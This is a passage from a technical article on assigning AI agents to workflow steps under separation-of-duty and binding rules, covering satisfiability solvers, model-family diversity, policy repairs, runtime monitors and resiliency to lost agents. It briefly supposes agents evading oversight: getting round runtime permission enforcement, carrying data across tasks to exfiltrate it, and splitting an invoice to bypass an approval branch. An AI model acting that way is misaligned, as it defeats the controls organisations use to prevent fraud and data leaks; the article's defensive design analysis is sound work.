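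Binding rules need a little more work. If one rule binds s to t and another binds t to u, the same copy must perform all three steps, so they form one bound group. A step without a binding rule is a group of its own. With both types of rule:

**A workflow has a valid assignment exactly when every bound group has a kind of agent authorised for all its steps, and no separation rule applies between two steps of the same group.**

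The proof is the same, with one new copy for each group instead of each step. In the invoice workflow, a rule binding s1 to s2 causes no problem because A may perform both. A rule binding s2 to s4 makes the workflow impossible, however many copies are added, because only A may enter invoices and A may not release payments.

The fifth rule shows how little this kind of separation may achieve. If the administrator starts a second copy of B, the assignment A, A, B₁, C, B₂ satisfies all five rules. In fact, a second copy of any of the three agents would do:

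| Agent copied | Valid assignment | Steps now divided between copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A₁, A₁, A₂, B, C | entering and approving the invoice |
| B | A, A, B₁, C, B₂ | approving the invoice and reconciling the account |
| C | A, A, B, C₁, C₂ | releasing the payment and reconciling the account |

The solver accepts all three assignments. But with two copies of B, the same model with the same permissions still approves the invoice and reconciles the account, which is what the auditor objected to. This is close to the self-approval that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns about.

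Two limits on copying bring back the original problem. The first is that people cannot be copied. In a workflow with only separation rules, the organisation can assign a new agent copy to every step that an agent may perform and leave those steps out of the search. It still has to solve the ordinary WSP for the steps reserved for people.

The other limit is a cap on the number of copies, perhaps to control cost or to restrict how many agents see a customer's data. If one kind of agent may perform every step, but the organisation allows only three copies for the whole workflow, each copy corresponds to a colour. Deciding whether three copies are enough is then the same as deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours, which is NP-hard.

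### When rules require different model families

Copying doesn't help if a separation rule requires different model families, which an organisation may want when a shared mistake would be serious. Suppose first that all the rules are of this type. For each step s, let L(s) be the set of families that contain an agent authorised for s. The organisation must choose one family from each L(s) so that separated steps get different families. It can then assign each step to any agent in the chosen family that is authorised for that step.

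This is *list colouring*, a version of graph colouring in which each point has its own list of permitted colours. The points are steps and the colours are families. Any list-colouring problem can arise as a workflow, because an organisation can authorise agents from any families for each step, so the two problems are equally hard.

Golovach, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on the Computational Complexity of Colouring Graphs with Forbidden Subgraphs*, give the known results for a fixed number of colours. In terms of families:

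- **With one or two families**, a program can always find the answer in polynomial time.
- **With three or more families**, the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but that a proposed answer is easy to check.

With two families, choosing one for a step forces every step separated from it to use the other. The search continues along the rules until every connected step has a family or a contradiction appears. If there is a contradiction, the search starts again with the other family for the first step. If that fails too, no valid assignment exists. Steps with no chain of rules between them can be solved separately.

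With three families, a choice for one step may leave two options for the next, so the program may have to explore many combinations. This can happen even when the rules are sparse. *List 3-Coloring on Comb-Convex and Caterpillar-Convex Bipartite Graphs* (2023) cites a proof that the problem remains NP-complete even when each point has exactly three lines and the points form two halves with lines only between them. In a workflow with that structure, two families would be enough if both could perform every step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the authorised sets.

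The invoice workflow needs at least two families under its four original rules. One family can register the supplier, enter the invoice and release the payment, while the other approves the invoice and reconciles the account. The fifth rule raises the minimum to three, because s3, s4 and s5 must then all use different families. Three are enough, since s1 and s2 can use the same family as s4.

These minimums assume that the organisation can authorise any family for any step. With the existing scopes, the result also depends on which agents share a model. If A and B share one, as in the earlier example, the workflow has two families but no valid assignment. If A and C share a model and B uses another, the assignment A, A, B, C, B satisfies all four original rules at the family level.

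For a larger workflow, a solver can find the minimum. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* describes a method for software companies that design workflows before they know a customer's staff. The designer invents users who are each allowed to perform every step, then finds the smallest number of them that can complete the workflow. The designer halves the range of possible answers with each check, so a workflow with k steps needs about log₂ k checks, or five for 20 steps. The same method finds the minimum number of families if the designer treats each invented user as a family.

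Many workflows will have rules at both levels, such as different families for entering and approving an invoice but only different copies for releasing and reconciling. If copies are free, a modeller can reduce this mixture to list colouring:

1. Merge the steps in each bound group, and stop if a separation rule applies within a group.
2. For each group, list the families that have an agent authorised for all its steps.
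3. Choose families for the groups so that every family-level separation rule holds.
4. Give each group a new copy of a suitable agent from its chosen family, which satisfies the copy-level separation rules.

Without free copies, the program has to group the steps at both levels. Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, do this for users in departments, and model families fit the same structure. Their program first decides which steps share a user and which share a department. It then checks which departments have enough authorised users for each set of steps, and assigns each set to a different department. For k steps, the worst-case time bound is about 3ᵏ times the usual bound for rules that only compare users.

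### Many steps and few families

The reassuring results for human staff depend on having few steps and many users. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because most constraint problems have many variables and few possible values for each. Agent workflows with family-level rules may return to the more usual form:

| | Typical human workflow | Possible agent workflow |
|---|---|---|
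| Steps | few | many |
| Choices for each step | many users | a few model families |
| Effect of adding steps | limited, because there are few | the search can grow exponentially |
| Does Wang and Li's shortcut help? | yes, for steps with many authorised users | no, because steps outnumber families |

An agent system can reach a large number of steps if, for example, it breaks work into small tasks or a modeller has to write out each round of a loop separately. Ten rounds of a five-step process make 50 steps, which is the limit of Karapetyan and Gutin's 60-second tests. Those tests used different rules and many more users, so they give only a rough idea of how a solver would perform with a few families.

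The result for three families rules out an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly only with the number of families, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Such an algorithm would be useful because the number of families stays small. Trying every combination also quickly becomes impossible. With three families, 20 steps have about 3.5 billion combinations, and 100 steps have about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

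Many long workflows will still be easy to check because their rules have a simple structure. Suppose each step only has to differ from the one before it, as in a chain of work and checks. A program can start with the last step. If that step has at least two authorised families, it can be filled whichever family the previous step uses, so the program removes it. If it has only one, the program removes that family from the previous step's list and then removes the last step. The program repeats this until one step remains or a list becomes empty. An empty list means that no valid assignment exists.

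This works for any number of families and for any rules that branch without forming a loop. The invoice workflow's four original rules have this structure, but the fifth creates the triangle.

The problem is also easy when every step has more authorised families than separation rules. The organisation can then fill the steps in any order. For example, a step with two rules and three authorised families always has a family available, because the steps it must differ from use at most two of them. If there are only three families in total, this guarantee applies only when each step has at most two rules.

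For other workflows, the practical approach is to run a solver with a time limit. If the solver runs out of time, the organisation still doesn't know whether the workflow can be completed, so it should not conclude that its rules are too strict.

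## Repairing a workflow that has no valid assignment

When a solver finds no valid assignment for a workflow, the organisation still has to work out what to change. With the auditor's fifth rule, s3 ≠ s5, the invoice workflow has ten requirements (five authorised sets and five separation rules), only some of which cause the conflict.

### Finding the requirements that conflict

*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) defines the usual terms. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of requirements that cannot all be met together, but dropping any one of them allows the rest to be met. A requirement is *critical* if dropping it alone allows all the other requirements in the problem to be met together. Every minimal unsatisfiable subset contains all the critical requirements.

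A program can find such a subset by dropping each requirement in turn and running the solver again. If the workflow is still impossible, the requirement stays out. If the workflow becomes possible, the program puts the requirement back. For an authorised set, dropping the requirement means letting any of the three agents perform the step. Ten runs of the solver reduce the invoice workflow to seven requirements:

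- only A may enter the invoice (s2);
- only B or C may release the payment (s4);
- only B or C may reconcile the account (s5);
- s2 ≠ s3, s3 ≠ s4, s4 ≠ s5 and s3 ≠ s5.

Together they leave only B and C for three steps that need three different agents. The other three requirements (who may register suppliers, who may approve invoices, and the rule s1 ≠ s3) do not contribute to the conflict. Authorising C to approve invoices would not help, because C is already one of the two agents available for the three steps.

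All seven requirements are critical, so this is the only conflict, and relaxing any one of them is enough to repair the workflow. Larger workflows can contain several separate conflicts, so resolving one may leave others.

### Comparing the repairs

Six combinations of agent and step are currently forbidden. Allowing any one of four of them would make the workflow possible: A releasing payments, A reconciling the account, B entering invoices, or C entering invoices. The organisation could also add another principal or drop a rule.

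| Repair | A valid assignment | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| let A reconcile | A, A, B, C, A | A checks the account for invoices it entered |
| let A release payments | A, A, B, A, C | A can invent a supplier and pay it if B approves |
| let B enter invoices | B, B, A, C, B | B holds the permissions for all five steps |
| have a person reconcile | A, A, B, C, person | little, if the person checks properly |
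| add a copy of B | A, A, B₁, C, B₂ | the same model and scope approve and reconcile |
| drop s3 ≠ s5 | A, A, B, C, B | the approver can hide a bad approval |
| drop s4 ≠ s5 | A, A, B, C, C | the agent that pays can hide a wrong payment |
| drop s3 ≠ s4 | A, A, B, B, C | one agent both approves and pays |
| drop s2 ≠ s3 | B, A, A, B, C | A approves an invoice it entered |

Letting A reconcile leaves all five rules in place, and A still cannot move money without B and C. But reconciliation is meant to catch errors that the earlier steps missed. If A misread an amount when it entered the invoice, it may well accept the same amount when it checks the account. An auditor who objected to the approver reconciling would probably object to this too and ask for a sixth rule, s2 ≠ s5, which would again leave the workflow with no valid assignment.

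Counting new permissions is a poor way to choose a repair. A needs two more permissions to reconcile the account (viewing bank statements and editing the ledger) but only one more to release payments. Letting A release payments is more dangerous, because A could then register a false supplier, enter its invoice and send the money, with B's approval as the only check.

Adding a copy of B is easy and satisfies the fifth rule as written, but copies can easily satisfy any rule of this kind without providing much protection. If the auditor wants a different model family, the repair fails.

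The best choice for the fifth step is probably a person other than the one who directs the agents. Reconciliation happens after payment, so this person can do it in a batch at the end of the day without delaying payments to suppliers. Having a person approve invoices instead would also resolve the conflict and could prevent a fraudulent payment, but every invoice would have to wait for that person.

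### Putting a price on each violation

In a larger workflow there may be too many possible repairs to compare in a table. Crampton, Gutin and Karapetyan (2015), in *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, give each violation a weight and look for the assignment π with the lowest total:

w(π) = w_C(π) + w_A(π)

w_C(π) is the total weight of the rules that π breaks, and w_A(π) is the total weight for steps given to principals who lack authorisation. The lowest possible sum of the two is zero exactly when the workflow has a valid assignment.

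Suppose the organisation chooses these weights for the invoice workflow:

| Violation | Weight |
|---|---|
| A reconciles the account | 4 |
| breaking s3 ≠ s5 | 6 |
| any other unauthorised performer | 15 |
| breaking any other rule | 20 |

The lowest-weight assignment is A, A, B, C, A, with a total of 4. The method also allows a weight for a whole set of steps, so the organisation could set a weight of 4 if A only reconciles an invoice and 9 if A also entered it. Only A may enter invoices, so the higher weight applies whenever A reconciles, and the lowest-weight assignment becomes A, A, B, C, B, which breaks the fifth rule with a weight of 6. The calculation is exact, but its result depends on somebody's estimate of risk.

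The result is an exception for one run that leaves the permissions and rules unchanged. Crampton and colleagues compare it to emergency access in hospitals, where refusing a request can do more harm than granting it. They add that a low total helps locate the bottleneck, since the workflow needs only a few small exceptions to finish. Letting software apply such exceptions automatically would be risky, because an attacker who could take one agent offline might then cause the system to choose an assignment that breaks a separation rule.

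Finding the assignment with the lowest penalty takes more work than finding a valid one, though the worst-case running time grows similarly for user-independent rules. The paper's program builds patterns step by step and abandons any whose penalty already equals or exceeds that of the best assignment found so far. Given an hour for each heavily constrained artificial workflow, it solved every case of up to 32 steps, while CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package, was reliable only up to 22.

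A single total can hide an important difference. Permissions are usually the organisation's own choice, while the law may require some of the rules. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* therefore keeps the two costs apart and lists every assignment that no other assignment beats on one cost without being worse on the other. This list is called a *Pareto front*. With the first set of weights, it has two entries for the invoice workflow:

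| Assignment | Cost of broken rules | Cost of missing permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C, A | 0 | 4 |
| A, A, B, C, B | 6 | 0 |

If the fifth rule is a legal requirement, only the first option is acceptable, whatever the totals. For workflows with branches, Crampton and colleagues also define a version of the problem in which the task is to decide whether every possible run has an assignment whose total is within a set budget.

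### Asking whether any set of permissions would work

The valued WSP leaves the permissions unchanged and assigns a penalty to each exception. An organisation that expects to process thousands of invoices would rather correct the permissions once. Bergé and colleagues introduced the authorization policy existence problem, which is to decide whether any set of permissions would meet the rules.

Its input includes an outer limit, which states the most that the organisation is willing to grant to each principal. A solution is a set of permissions within that limit that gives every step at least one authorised principal and obeys the rules. The rules now apply to who *holds* a permission, so separation and binding each come in two strengths. Writing H(s) for the set of principals with permission for step s:

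| Rule | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| strict separation | H(s) ∩ H(t) = ∅ | nobody holds both permissions |
| loose separation | H(s) ≠ H(t) | somebody holds one but not the other |
| strict binding | H(s) = H(t) | exactly the same principals hold both |
| loose binding | H(s) ∩ H(t) ≠ ∅ | at least one principal holds both |

If each step may have only one holder, the two strengths coincide and the problem becomes the ordinary WSP. Bergé and colleagues also prove that a workflow whose only rules are strict separations has an acceptable set of permissions exactly when the WSP, with the outer limit as its authorised sets, has a valid assignment. This is because, if a set of permissions works, the organisation can keep one holder for each step and remove the rest without creating new overlap.

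For the invoice workflow under its four original rules, the valid assignment therefore gives a stricter set of permissions. A keeps registering suppliers and entering invoices, B keeps approving and reconciling, and C keeps releasing payments, so no agent holds both permissions in any separated pair. With the fifth rule added, no such set exists within the current scopes. If the organisation were willing to let any agent hold any permission, it could move reconciling to A, leaving B with only approving and C with only releasing.

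Strict separation needs more agents if the organisation also wants a spare for each step. Approving, releasing and reconciling must then have two authorised agents each, and no agent can be authorised for more than one of these steps, so the workflow needs at least six agents.

There are far more sets of permissions than assignments. Three agents and five steps allow 3⁵ = 243 assignments but 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets of permissions. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2021) show in *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem* that with unrestricted rules, deciding whether a valid set of permissions exists is NP-complete even for a single resource. With the common types of rule, the problem remains manageable when there are few steps. The paper also weights broken rules, so that a program can return the least bad set of permissions when no valid one exists. The weight of a broken separation rule can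 grow with the number of principals who hold both permissions.

### Choosing the cheapest change

Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in *Optimal Workflow-aware Authorizations*, keep the separation and binding rules fixed and look for the cheapest change in permissions that lets the work finish. They assign permissions through roles and count three kinds of cost:

- **risk**, for each role that someone holds after the change;
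- **maintenance**, such as salaries and licences, for each of those roles;
- **administration**, for each role that the organisation adds or removes.

In one example, a company is paying an invoice when Alice and Dave go on holiday. Claire has already decided whether to approve the payment. If she refused it, the workflow returns to the start, and somebody has to check the invoice and prepare the payment again. Claire is the only person left with permission for those tasks, but the rules bar whoever decides on approval from doing them.

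The lowest-cost repair makes Emma a procurement manager. This adds 12 for risk, 5 for maintenance and 3 for administration, bringing the cost of the whole arrangement to 43. Another solution gives Bob an extra role as procurement clerk and makes Fritz an accountant, for a total of 46. The choice depends on the risk score of a procurement manager. Claire is already one, so raising the score increases both totals, but the increase counts twice if Emma becomes one too. The second solution therefore has the lower cost if the score rises by more than 3. The paper raises the score by exactly 3 and reports that the second solution is better, but by its own cost formula both solutions then cost 49.

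Basin and colleagues prove that this optimisation is NP-complete, as is deciding whether the run can finish at all. Ordinary optimisation software solved their examples in about a tenth of a second, but the time grew exponentially on larger random cases.

For AI agents, risk makes up almost all of the cost, and it is the hardest of the three costs to estimate. An agent that already runs needs no extra salary for a second role, and an administrator can widen its scope in a few minutes. If the organisation leaves the risk scores low because nobody has thought about them, the program will keep recommending wider scopes for existing agents over bringing in a person.

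### Holding two permissions or using both

A repair can also restrict too much. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often rules against risky pairs of permissions block legitimate work. The study used 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed.

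In the design under test, an agent gets a permission only if three filters allow it. The first is a ceiling for the whole department. The second is a classifier, a model that reads the task description and predicts the permissions the task needs. The third is a set of three rules that break up risky pairs:

- an agent that can read the database loses web requests, except in Data and Analytics;
- an agent that can read the database loses external email, except in Security, Customer Success, Finance, and Data and Analytics;
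- an agent that can read uploaded files loses web requests, in every department.

The purpose is to stop an agent from reading private data or a malicious file and then sending information out of the company. The exceptions cover combinations that the company's written policy allows.

Noyan first applied the rules after the classifier had narrowed the permissions to what each task seemed to need. On the 100 tasks held back for testing, the preferred classifier never left a forbidden pair in place, so the rules had no effect. Without the exceptions, however, the first two rules left five more tasks unable to finish.

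The result changed when Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to everything that a department's ceiling allows:

| Department | Tasks | Blocked tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 9 | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 90 | 28 | 31.1% |
| Security | 90 | 20 | 22.2% |
| the other three | 270 | 0 | 0% |

In return, the rules reduced the total risk score of the permissions in the three affected departments by between 11.5% and 13.6%.

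The rules were meant to stop an agent from using two permissions together, but they stopped it from holding both. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The 28 tasks in Data and Analytics all needed web requests, and none needed an uploaded file. But every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the third rule removed web requests from every department.

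The same mistake would break the invoice workflow, even without the fifth rule. B and C can each release payments and reconcile the account. Suppose an administrator enforces s4 ≠ s5 by removing the permission to reconcile from any agent that can also release payments. Both agents lose it, so nobody can reconcile. The workflow only needs one agent to release and a different one to reconcile, so the administrator could have checked the agents performing those steps in each run and still left the workflow possible to complete. If the organisation does want to forbid any agent from holding both permissions, it should choose which one each agent loses, as a solution to the policy existence problem does, instead of always removing the same one.

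Noyan proposes enforcing the pairs while the task runs. The system would let an agent hold both permissions and block the second only after the task had used the first. In principle, this would have allowed 56 of the 57 tasks, but Noyan did not test it. This approach also gives weaker protection, because an agent that found a way around the enforcement could use both permissions. Unless the system tracks data between tasks, an agent could also read the database in one task, keep notes, and send them out in the next.

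Which version to use therefore depends on the threat. Comparing the performers within each run is usually enough for fraud on a single invoice. If the concern is a compromised agent, removing one of the permissions is safer, as long as the workflow can still finish without it.

The classifier avoids most of the conflict by granting permissions for one task at a time, but it makes mistakes. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025 that was given six examples.

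| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| tasks missing a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| tasks with a permission they did not need | 23% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for use in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90, which roughly means that at least nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions. The strictest setting for RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.94 but left 27% of tasks missing a permission.

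These errors would add up in a workflow with several steps. If each step of the invoice workflow were a separate task and errors were independent, about 31% of runs with RoBERTa-large and 56% with Haiku would get every permission they needed. The other runs could not finish, even with a valid assignment, unless somebody granted the missing permissions by hand.

The security gain was large, though. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the department ceilings removed 28% of the total risk score, and adding the classifier raised this to 84%. That measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so it makes a strict system look better than it is. The study used only harmless tasks, so it does not show how the classifier would respond to a task description written by an attacker. The blocking rates are also somewhat high because Noyan treated all data as belonging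 to the most sensitive category.

### How a repair can break another workflow

Agents usually take part in more than one workflow, so repairing one workflow can leave another with no valid assignment. In the basic WSP, adding a permission never does this, but moving a permission from one agent to another can.

Suppose the organisation lets A reconcile the account, and then removes that permission from B. B approves every invoice, so under the fifth rule it will never reconcile one, and the invoice workflow still has its valid assignment (A, A, B, C, A). But in a separate refund workflow, only A can record a refund and only C can issue it, and neither may reconcile a refund it has handled, so only B could reconcile refunds. The repair to the invoice workflow has made the refund workflow impossible to complete, and nobody will notice until a customer asks for a refund.

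Before removing a permission or adding a rule, the organisation should list the workflows that use that permission or fall under that rule, and run the solver on all of them.

When permissions run out with use, as in the policy language Agenra, even widening one can break a workflow. In the example of the agent that must delete X and Y, the permission for Y could be widened to cover X as well. If the agent then deletes X first, the system counts that deletion against the widened permission, and the agent can no longer delete Y. The change also lets the agent delete X twice, once with each permission, which the original policy ruled out.

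Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried several edits to this policy. They counted how many of six legitimate ways of deleting the objects survived, and checked whether the new policy allowed any forbidden sequence:

| Edit | Legitimate sequences that survive | Allows a forbidden sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| widen the permission for Y to cover X | 4 of 6 | yes |
| remove the permission for X | 1 of 6 | no |
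| add a second permission for X | 6 of 6 | yes |
| allow more than one deletion of Y | 6 of 6 | yes |
| swap the order of the two permissions | 6 of 6 | no |

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one single-use permission lets the agent delete X or Y, and another lets it delete X or Z. The agent deletes X first. If the system uses up the first permission, the agent cannot delete Y later, and if it uses up the second, the agent cannot delete Z. The system has to choose before the agent requests the next deletion, so some legitimate sequence will fail.

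Agenra compares the old and new lists of permissions before the change takes effect. Three kinds of edit pass automatically: raising a usage limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, and reordering permissions that never apply to the same request. For other edits, the program tries to prove that whenever the old list has enough usage left to allow a request, the new list does too, and that this remains true after the request is counted against both lists' limits. If it succeeds, every sequence of requests that worked before still works, whatever its length. The proof assumes that the agent makes one request at a time and that tools return the same results under both lists.

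Of the 51 edits in the paper's tests, 21 preserved every workflow. The automatic rules certified 16 of these, and the step-by-step comparison certified the other five. Neither certified any of the remaining 30 edits. In separate timing tests, the median check took between 0.07 and 0.14 seconds, fast enough to run on each change. The method can miss safe edits, so a failure to certify does not prove that an edit is harmful.

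A certificate also does not show whether the new permissions are secure. In another test, an agent had to email a report to one person, with a limit of one attempt. Raising the limit to two passed the check because every workflow that had worked before still did, but the agent could then send the report twice if a reviewer approved both messages. The same could happen with payments. Agenra counts failed attempts towards the limit, so an administrator might reasonably raise C's limit to two so that it can retry after a failed transfer. No workflow would break, but C could then pay the same invoice twice.

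## Keeping a workflow completable while it runs

Passing the check shows that a valid assignment exists, but nothing makes the agents follow it. Under its four original rules, the invoice workflow has exactly one valid assignment (A, A, B, C, B), but B also has permission to register suppliers. If B registers the supplier and A then enters the invoice, they break no rule. However, no agent can then approve the invoice, because s1 ≠ s3 excludes B, s2 ≠ s3 excludes A, and C does not have permission to approve.

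If A registers the supplier, exactly one agent can do each later step and the run finishes. A system that picked at random among the agents currently allowed would therefore leave half of its invoices stuck. The fault would be hard to trace, because the run stops two steps after the choice that caused it.

### Looking ahead before granting a step

The remedy is to grant a step only if the rest of the workflow can still be completed. When an agent requests a step, the system treats the request as granted, fixes the performers of all finished steps, and runs the solver on the remaining steps. It refuses the request if no valid assignment exists. This is the reference monitor that Crampton asked about.

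| Request | Performers for the remaining steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B registers the supplier | none possible | refuse |
| A registers the supplier | A, B, C, B | grant |
| A enters the invoice | B, C, B | grant |
| A approves the invoice | none possible (breaks s2 ≠ s3) | refuse |
| B approves the invoice | C, B | grant |

As long as the agents, permissions and rules stay the same, a run controlled in this way cannot get stuck. It starts with at least one valid assignment, and every granted step leaves at least one, so some agent can always take the next step.

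In the invoice workflow, the organisation could get the same result by removing B's permission to register suppliers, because using it never leads to a finished invoice. Removing such permissions is not enough in general. Suppose A and B may both perform any of three steps, but whoever performs the last step must not have performed either of the others. The valid assignments are A-A-B and B-B-A. Each permission is used in one of these, but if A performs the first step and B the second, nobody can perform the third.

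The system must handle requests within a run one at a time. In the same example, if the first two steps can run in parallel, A may request one while B requests the other. Granting either request alone is safe, but granting both prevents the run from being completed.

A workflow without loops or binding rules needs no looking ahead if every step has more authorised agents than separation rules linking it to earlier steps, because the earlier steps can then never exclude every agent. In the invoice workflow, only the approval step fails this condition, as it has two such rules and two authorised agents. Letting C approve invoices would fix this. C would then have permission both to approve invoices and to release payments, but s3 ≠ s4 would still stop it from doing both for the same invoice.

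### Keeping every branch open

In a workflow with branches, checking that the run can still finish may not be enough, because assigning a step to a user can block one branch while leaving another open. Basin and colleagues give an example in which one step is followed by either of two others. User 1 may perform all three steps, user 2 may perform only the first, and a separation-of-duty rule requires different users for the first step and one of the two alternatives. If user 1 performs the first step, the run can finish only through the other alternative.

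They call this an *obstruction*, meaning that the process allows a next step but no user may perform it. A deadlock is the extreme case, in which nothing can happen. Obstruction-free enforcement would keep both alternatives available by giving the first step to user 2.

Something outside the authorisation system, such as the amount on an invoice, may determine which branch a workflow takes. A monitor that keeps only one route open could then leave large invoices with no approver. An agent told to finish the job might try to get onto the open branch, for example by splitting a large invoice into two small ones.

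Basin and colleagues prove that deciding whether obstruction-free enforcement exists is NP-hard. Their exact method is impractical with many users because its running time is doubly exponential in the number of users and rules (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Their faster method, which looks for one fixed performer per step, took about 200 milliseconds on the loan-collateral workflow. Solving took only 15 of those milliseconds, and sending data between two computers took most of the rest. Tests with up to 50 users took only slightly longer.

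### Preparing the monitor in advance

Running a solver at every request repeats much of the same work. In *Automatically Finding Execution Scenarios to Deploy Security-Sensitive Workflows*, dos Santos, Ranise and colleagues do most of that work before the workflow starts. They use a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a system, to work backwards from the finished workflow. It builds a graph of every state from which the run can still finish under the separation rules.

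The graph uses placeholders such as "user 1" and "user 2" and leaves out permissions. A second program translates the graph into logical conditions, which the monitor combines with the current permissions and the record of finished steps. The monitor can then check each request with a database query.

In a trip-request workflow, employee a asks to file the request. Employee a has permission and has broken no rule, but the monitor refuses because only a may book the flight, and whoever files the request may not book it. If a filed the request, no one could book the flight. The monitor lets b file it instead. It later refuses to let b handle the car rental because a rule bars whoever filed the request from that step.

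| Workflow | Steps | States in the graph | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| trip request | 5 | 46 | about 1 s |
| IT financial reporting | 7 | 78 | about 3.5 s |
| quality budgeting | 9 | 171 | about 10.5 s |

These times come from a 2014 laptop. With six users, the trip-request graph represents 19,080 possible runs. It contains no permissions, so an administrator can change an agent's scope without rebuilding the graph, which is useful because agents' scopes can change often. Adding a step or rule does require a rebuild.

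For small workflows, speed alone is a weak reason to prepare a monitor. Karapetyan and colleagues' solver handled versions of these three workflows in under a millisecond each, so solving again at every request should take little time. The graph is more useful when the order of steps and the branches matter, because a plain solver ignores both.

A working version, called Cerberus, runs on a workflow platform from the software company SAP. Dos Santos and Ranise describe Cerberus in *On Run-time Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Security-Sensitive Workflows* as sitting between the screens staff use and the engine that runs the process. Staff can reach tasks only through those screens, and Cerberus does not control automated tasks. An agent calls tools directly, so an organisation would have to put the monitor at the gateway that all tool calls pass through.

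Cerberus also uses a separate monitor for each run, so it cannot enforce a rule that covers several runs, such as a ban on one agent approving every invoice from the same supplier. Dos Santos and Ranise suggest a central component that would collect the relevant history from all the monitors, but they have not built it.

### Planning for lost agents

Looking ahead protects a run only while the agents remain available. The invoice workflow fails under its four rules if any one of them disappears before the run starts:

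| Agent lost | Step that stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | enter invoice | no other agent has permission |
| B | approve invoice | only A has permission, and A entered the invoice |
| C | release payment | only B has permission, and B approved the invoice |

Wang and Li define three levels of resiliency to such losses. Philip Fong adds a fourth, one-shot resiliency, in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*. Each level corresponds to a game in which one player assigns principals to steps and an opponent makes up to t principals unavailable.

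| Level | When the opponent can act | Do the lost principals return? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| static | before the run starts | no | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| one-shot | once, at any point | no | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| decremental | repeatedly, up to t losses in total | no | PSPACE-complete |
| dynamic | before every step, up to t each time | yes, before the next loss | PSPACE-complete |

Each level is at least as strict as the one above it. Dynamic resiliency is the strictest because the opponent can remove a different principal at each step, even though removed principals return.

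The complexity classes reflect how the moves alternate. Solving the ordinary WSP means deciding whether an assignment exists. Static resiliency requires that an assignment exist for every possible loss, which is probably harder to check. One-shot resiliency adds the choices made before the loss. The decremental and dynamic games can have a long series of alternating moves, and PSPACE contains many games of this kind.

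Letting A also release payments, B enter invoices and C approve them would keep the invoice workflow completable if any one agent were lost before the start. Either of the remaining two agents could be paired with the other to finish it, with one registering the supplier, entering the invoice and releasing the payment, and the other approving and reconciling. With these three agents, fewer than three added permissions would not be enough.

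Whether a workflow can still be completed after losing an agent mid-run depends on which agents performed the earlier steps. If the widened workflow runs as A, A, B, C and B then becomes unavailable, nobody can reconcile, because C released the payment and A lacks permission to reconcile. If A releases the payment instead, either B or C can reconcile, and the run can be completed despite the loss of any one agent at any point. However, this assignment is less secure, because B's approval is then the only check against a fraudulent payment by A.

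The widened workflow still fails the dynamic test. The opponent removes A at the first step, so B registers the supplier. It then removes B, so A enters the invoice. Finally it removes C, the only agent still allowed to approve. In practice the organisation could wait for C to return, but the formal game does not allow this.

Fong proves that to check one-shot resiliency, it is enough to find one valid assignment, with its steps in order, such that the remaining workflow is statically resilient before each step. The check does not require a plan for every possible sequence of events. In the widened invoice workflow, assigning the steps in order to A, A, B, A and B meets this condition.

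Even the static test can be slow with many users. Dos Santos and colleagues check possible groups of absent users but skip any group whose absence matters no more than that of another group. With nine users and two absences, skipping groups cut the check of the quality-budgeting workflow from 36 groups to three and from 108 seconds to 11. With 27 users and eight absences, checking the same workflow took 36 minutes. The shortcut applies only when all the rules are separation rules.

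*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* proves that Wang and Li's resiliency problems are fixed-parameter tractable. The algorithm for the dynamic game is practical only when there are few steps and few absences. Fong objects that absences may be a fixed share of the staff, such as 5%, in which case their number grows with the organisation. For agents, the number of separate failures to plan for may be smaller, because many agents can fail for the same reason.

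### Losing every agent on a model

Dos Santos and colleagues point out that research on resiliency usually assumes that people can be absent but software is always available. Agents can also become unavailable, and several can fail at once. A spare copy of B helps if B crashes, but not if the model behind both copies becomes unavailable.

| Event | What the workflow loses |
|---|---|
| one instance crashes | one copy |
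| an administrator revokes a key | every copy that uses the key |
| a model has an outage | every agent on that model, until it returns |
| a vendor withdraws a model | every agent on that model, permanently |
| a security team suspends a model after an incident | every agent on that model, until the team clears it |

It therefore makes sense to list the groups of agents that would fail together and remove each group in turn. A workflow is statically resilient to the loss of any one group if, for every group G, a valid assignment exists using only the principals in U \ G. Checking five groups takes five solver runs, however many copies each group contains. The groups can overlap, since one agent may depend on a model, a key and a server.

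The three extra permissions above do not protect the invoice workflow against such a loss. If A and B share a model and it goes down, only C is left, and one agent cannot satisfy a separation rule alone. More copies of C could perform the steps that C is allowed to perform, but they would also lack permission to register suppliers or enter invoices.

If agents can be copied freely, the separation rules only require different copies, and there are no other rules, **the workflow can still be completed after losing any one model family exactly when every step has authorised agents in at least two families.** This follows from the earlier result on copying, since each remaining step can get a new copy from a surviving family.

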